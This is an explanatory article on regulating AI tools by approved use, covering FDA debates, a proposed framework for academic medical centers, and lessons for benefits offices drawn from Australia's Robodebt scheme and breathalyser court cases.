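Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that chatbots and AI companions need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health. Duties on developers could provide that oversight, but qualification and clearance cannot, because both begin with a declared use.

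The argument over whether FDA needs new rules predates the paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that the device lobby AdvaMed thought the agency's existing powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology thought its pathways needed updating. Meanwhile, companies are staying away from regulated uses. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig."

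### A separate rule for teaching hospitals

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, has proposed that Congress create a framework for AI that academic medical centers develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. The framework would fall between device regulation and no regulation. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the plan.

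It would suit a hospital that sets up a general-purpose model to search its own records for trial candidates, as Mass General Brigham did with RECTIFIER. The hospital would pay, could adapt the tool to its own notes, and would see the results quickly. But other hospitals would have little reason to trust a result from one center's records, and a large trial recruits at dozens of hospitals, many of them not academic. Differences in how hospitals screen matter little if an investigator confirms every patient, but a rating or an endpoint needs scores that mean the same thing at every site.

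### Could it work outside health?

The idea of approving a use instead of a model also applies, without much change, to benefits offices, tax authorities and courts, but these bodies often lack the system that supports it in drug development. A drug company has to file an application that shows how it used the tool. A reviewer outside the company reads the application and can reject the scores, and the company can lose its drug as a result. When a caseworker pastes a claimant's file into a chatbot, there may be no filing, no outside reviewer and no consequences for the office if the answer is wrong.

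Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows what can happen when data collected for one purpose are used for another, though it involved only arithmetic and no AI. To check people's benefits, the welfare agency took their yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year and was unemployed and on benefits for the other half appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and so to have been overpaid. The government wrongly collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people.

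From 2017 an appeals tribunal ruled against the Robodebt method in individual cases, but each ruling applied to one person, the tribunal didn't publish it, and the agency kept using the method. A reviewer is of limited use if its findings don't affect every decision made with the same tool.

Breath tests for drunk drivers have a better arrangement. The US road safety agency publishes a list of devices that meet its specifications. Each result is an exhibit in a court case, and a judge can exclude it. In 2023 the highest court in Massachusetts excluded several years of results from one type of machine because the state laboratory had withheld records of failed calibrations. The ruling affected about 27,000 cases. Approval for a bounded use could probably work for AI tools in court for the same reasons.

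American agencies have parts of such a system for AI. FedRAMP, a federal program, reviews the security of a cloud service once so that many agencies can rely on the review, but it doesn't assess how well the service performs a particular task. A White House memo of April 2025 told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to stop using it if it fell short. But the agencies judge their own compliance and can grant themselves waivers.

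A benefits office could come closer to drug regulation if every decision letter named the tool and version used, and if a tribunal could set aside all decisions made outside the approved use. Appeals alone would miss many errors, because people who were overpaid rarely complain and many who were underpaid give up. The tribunal would also need to review a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed.
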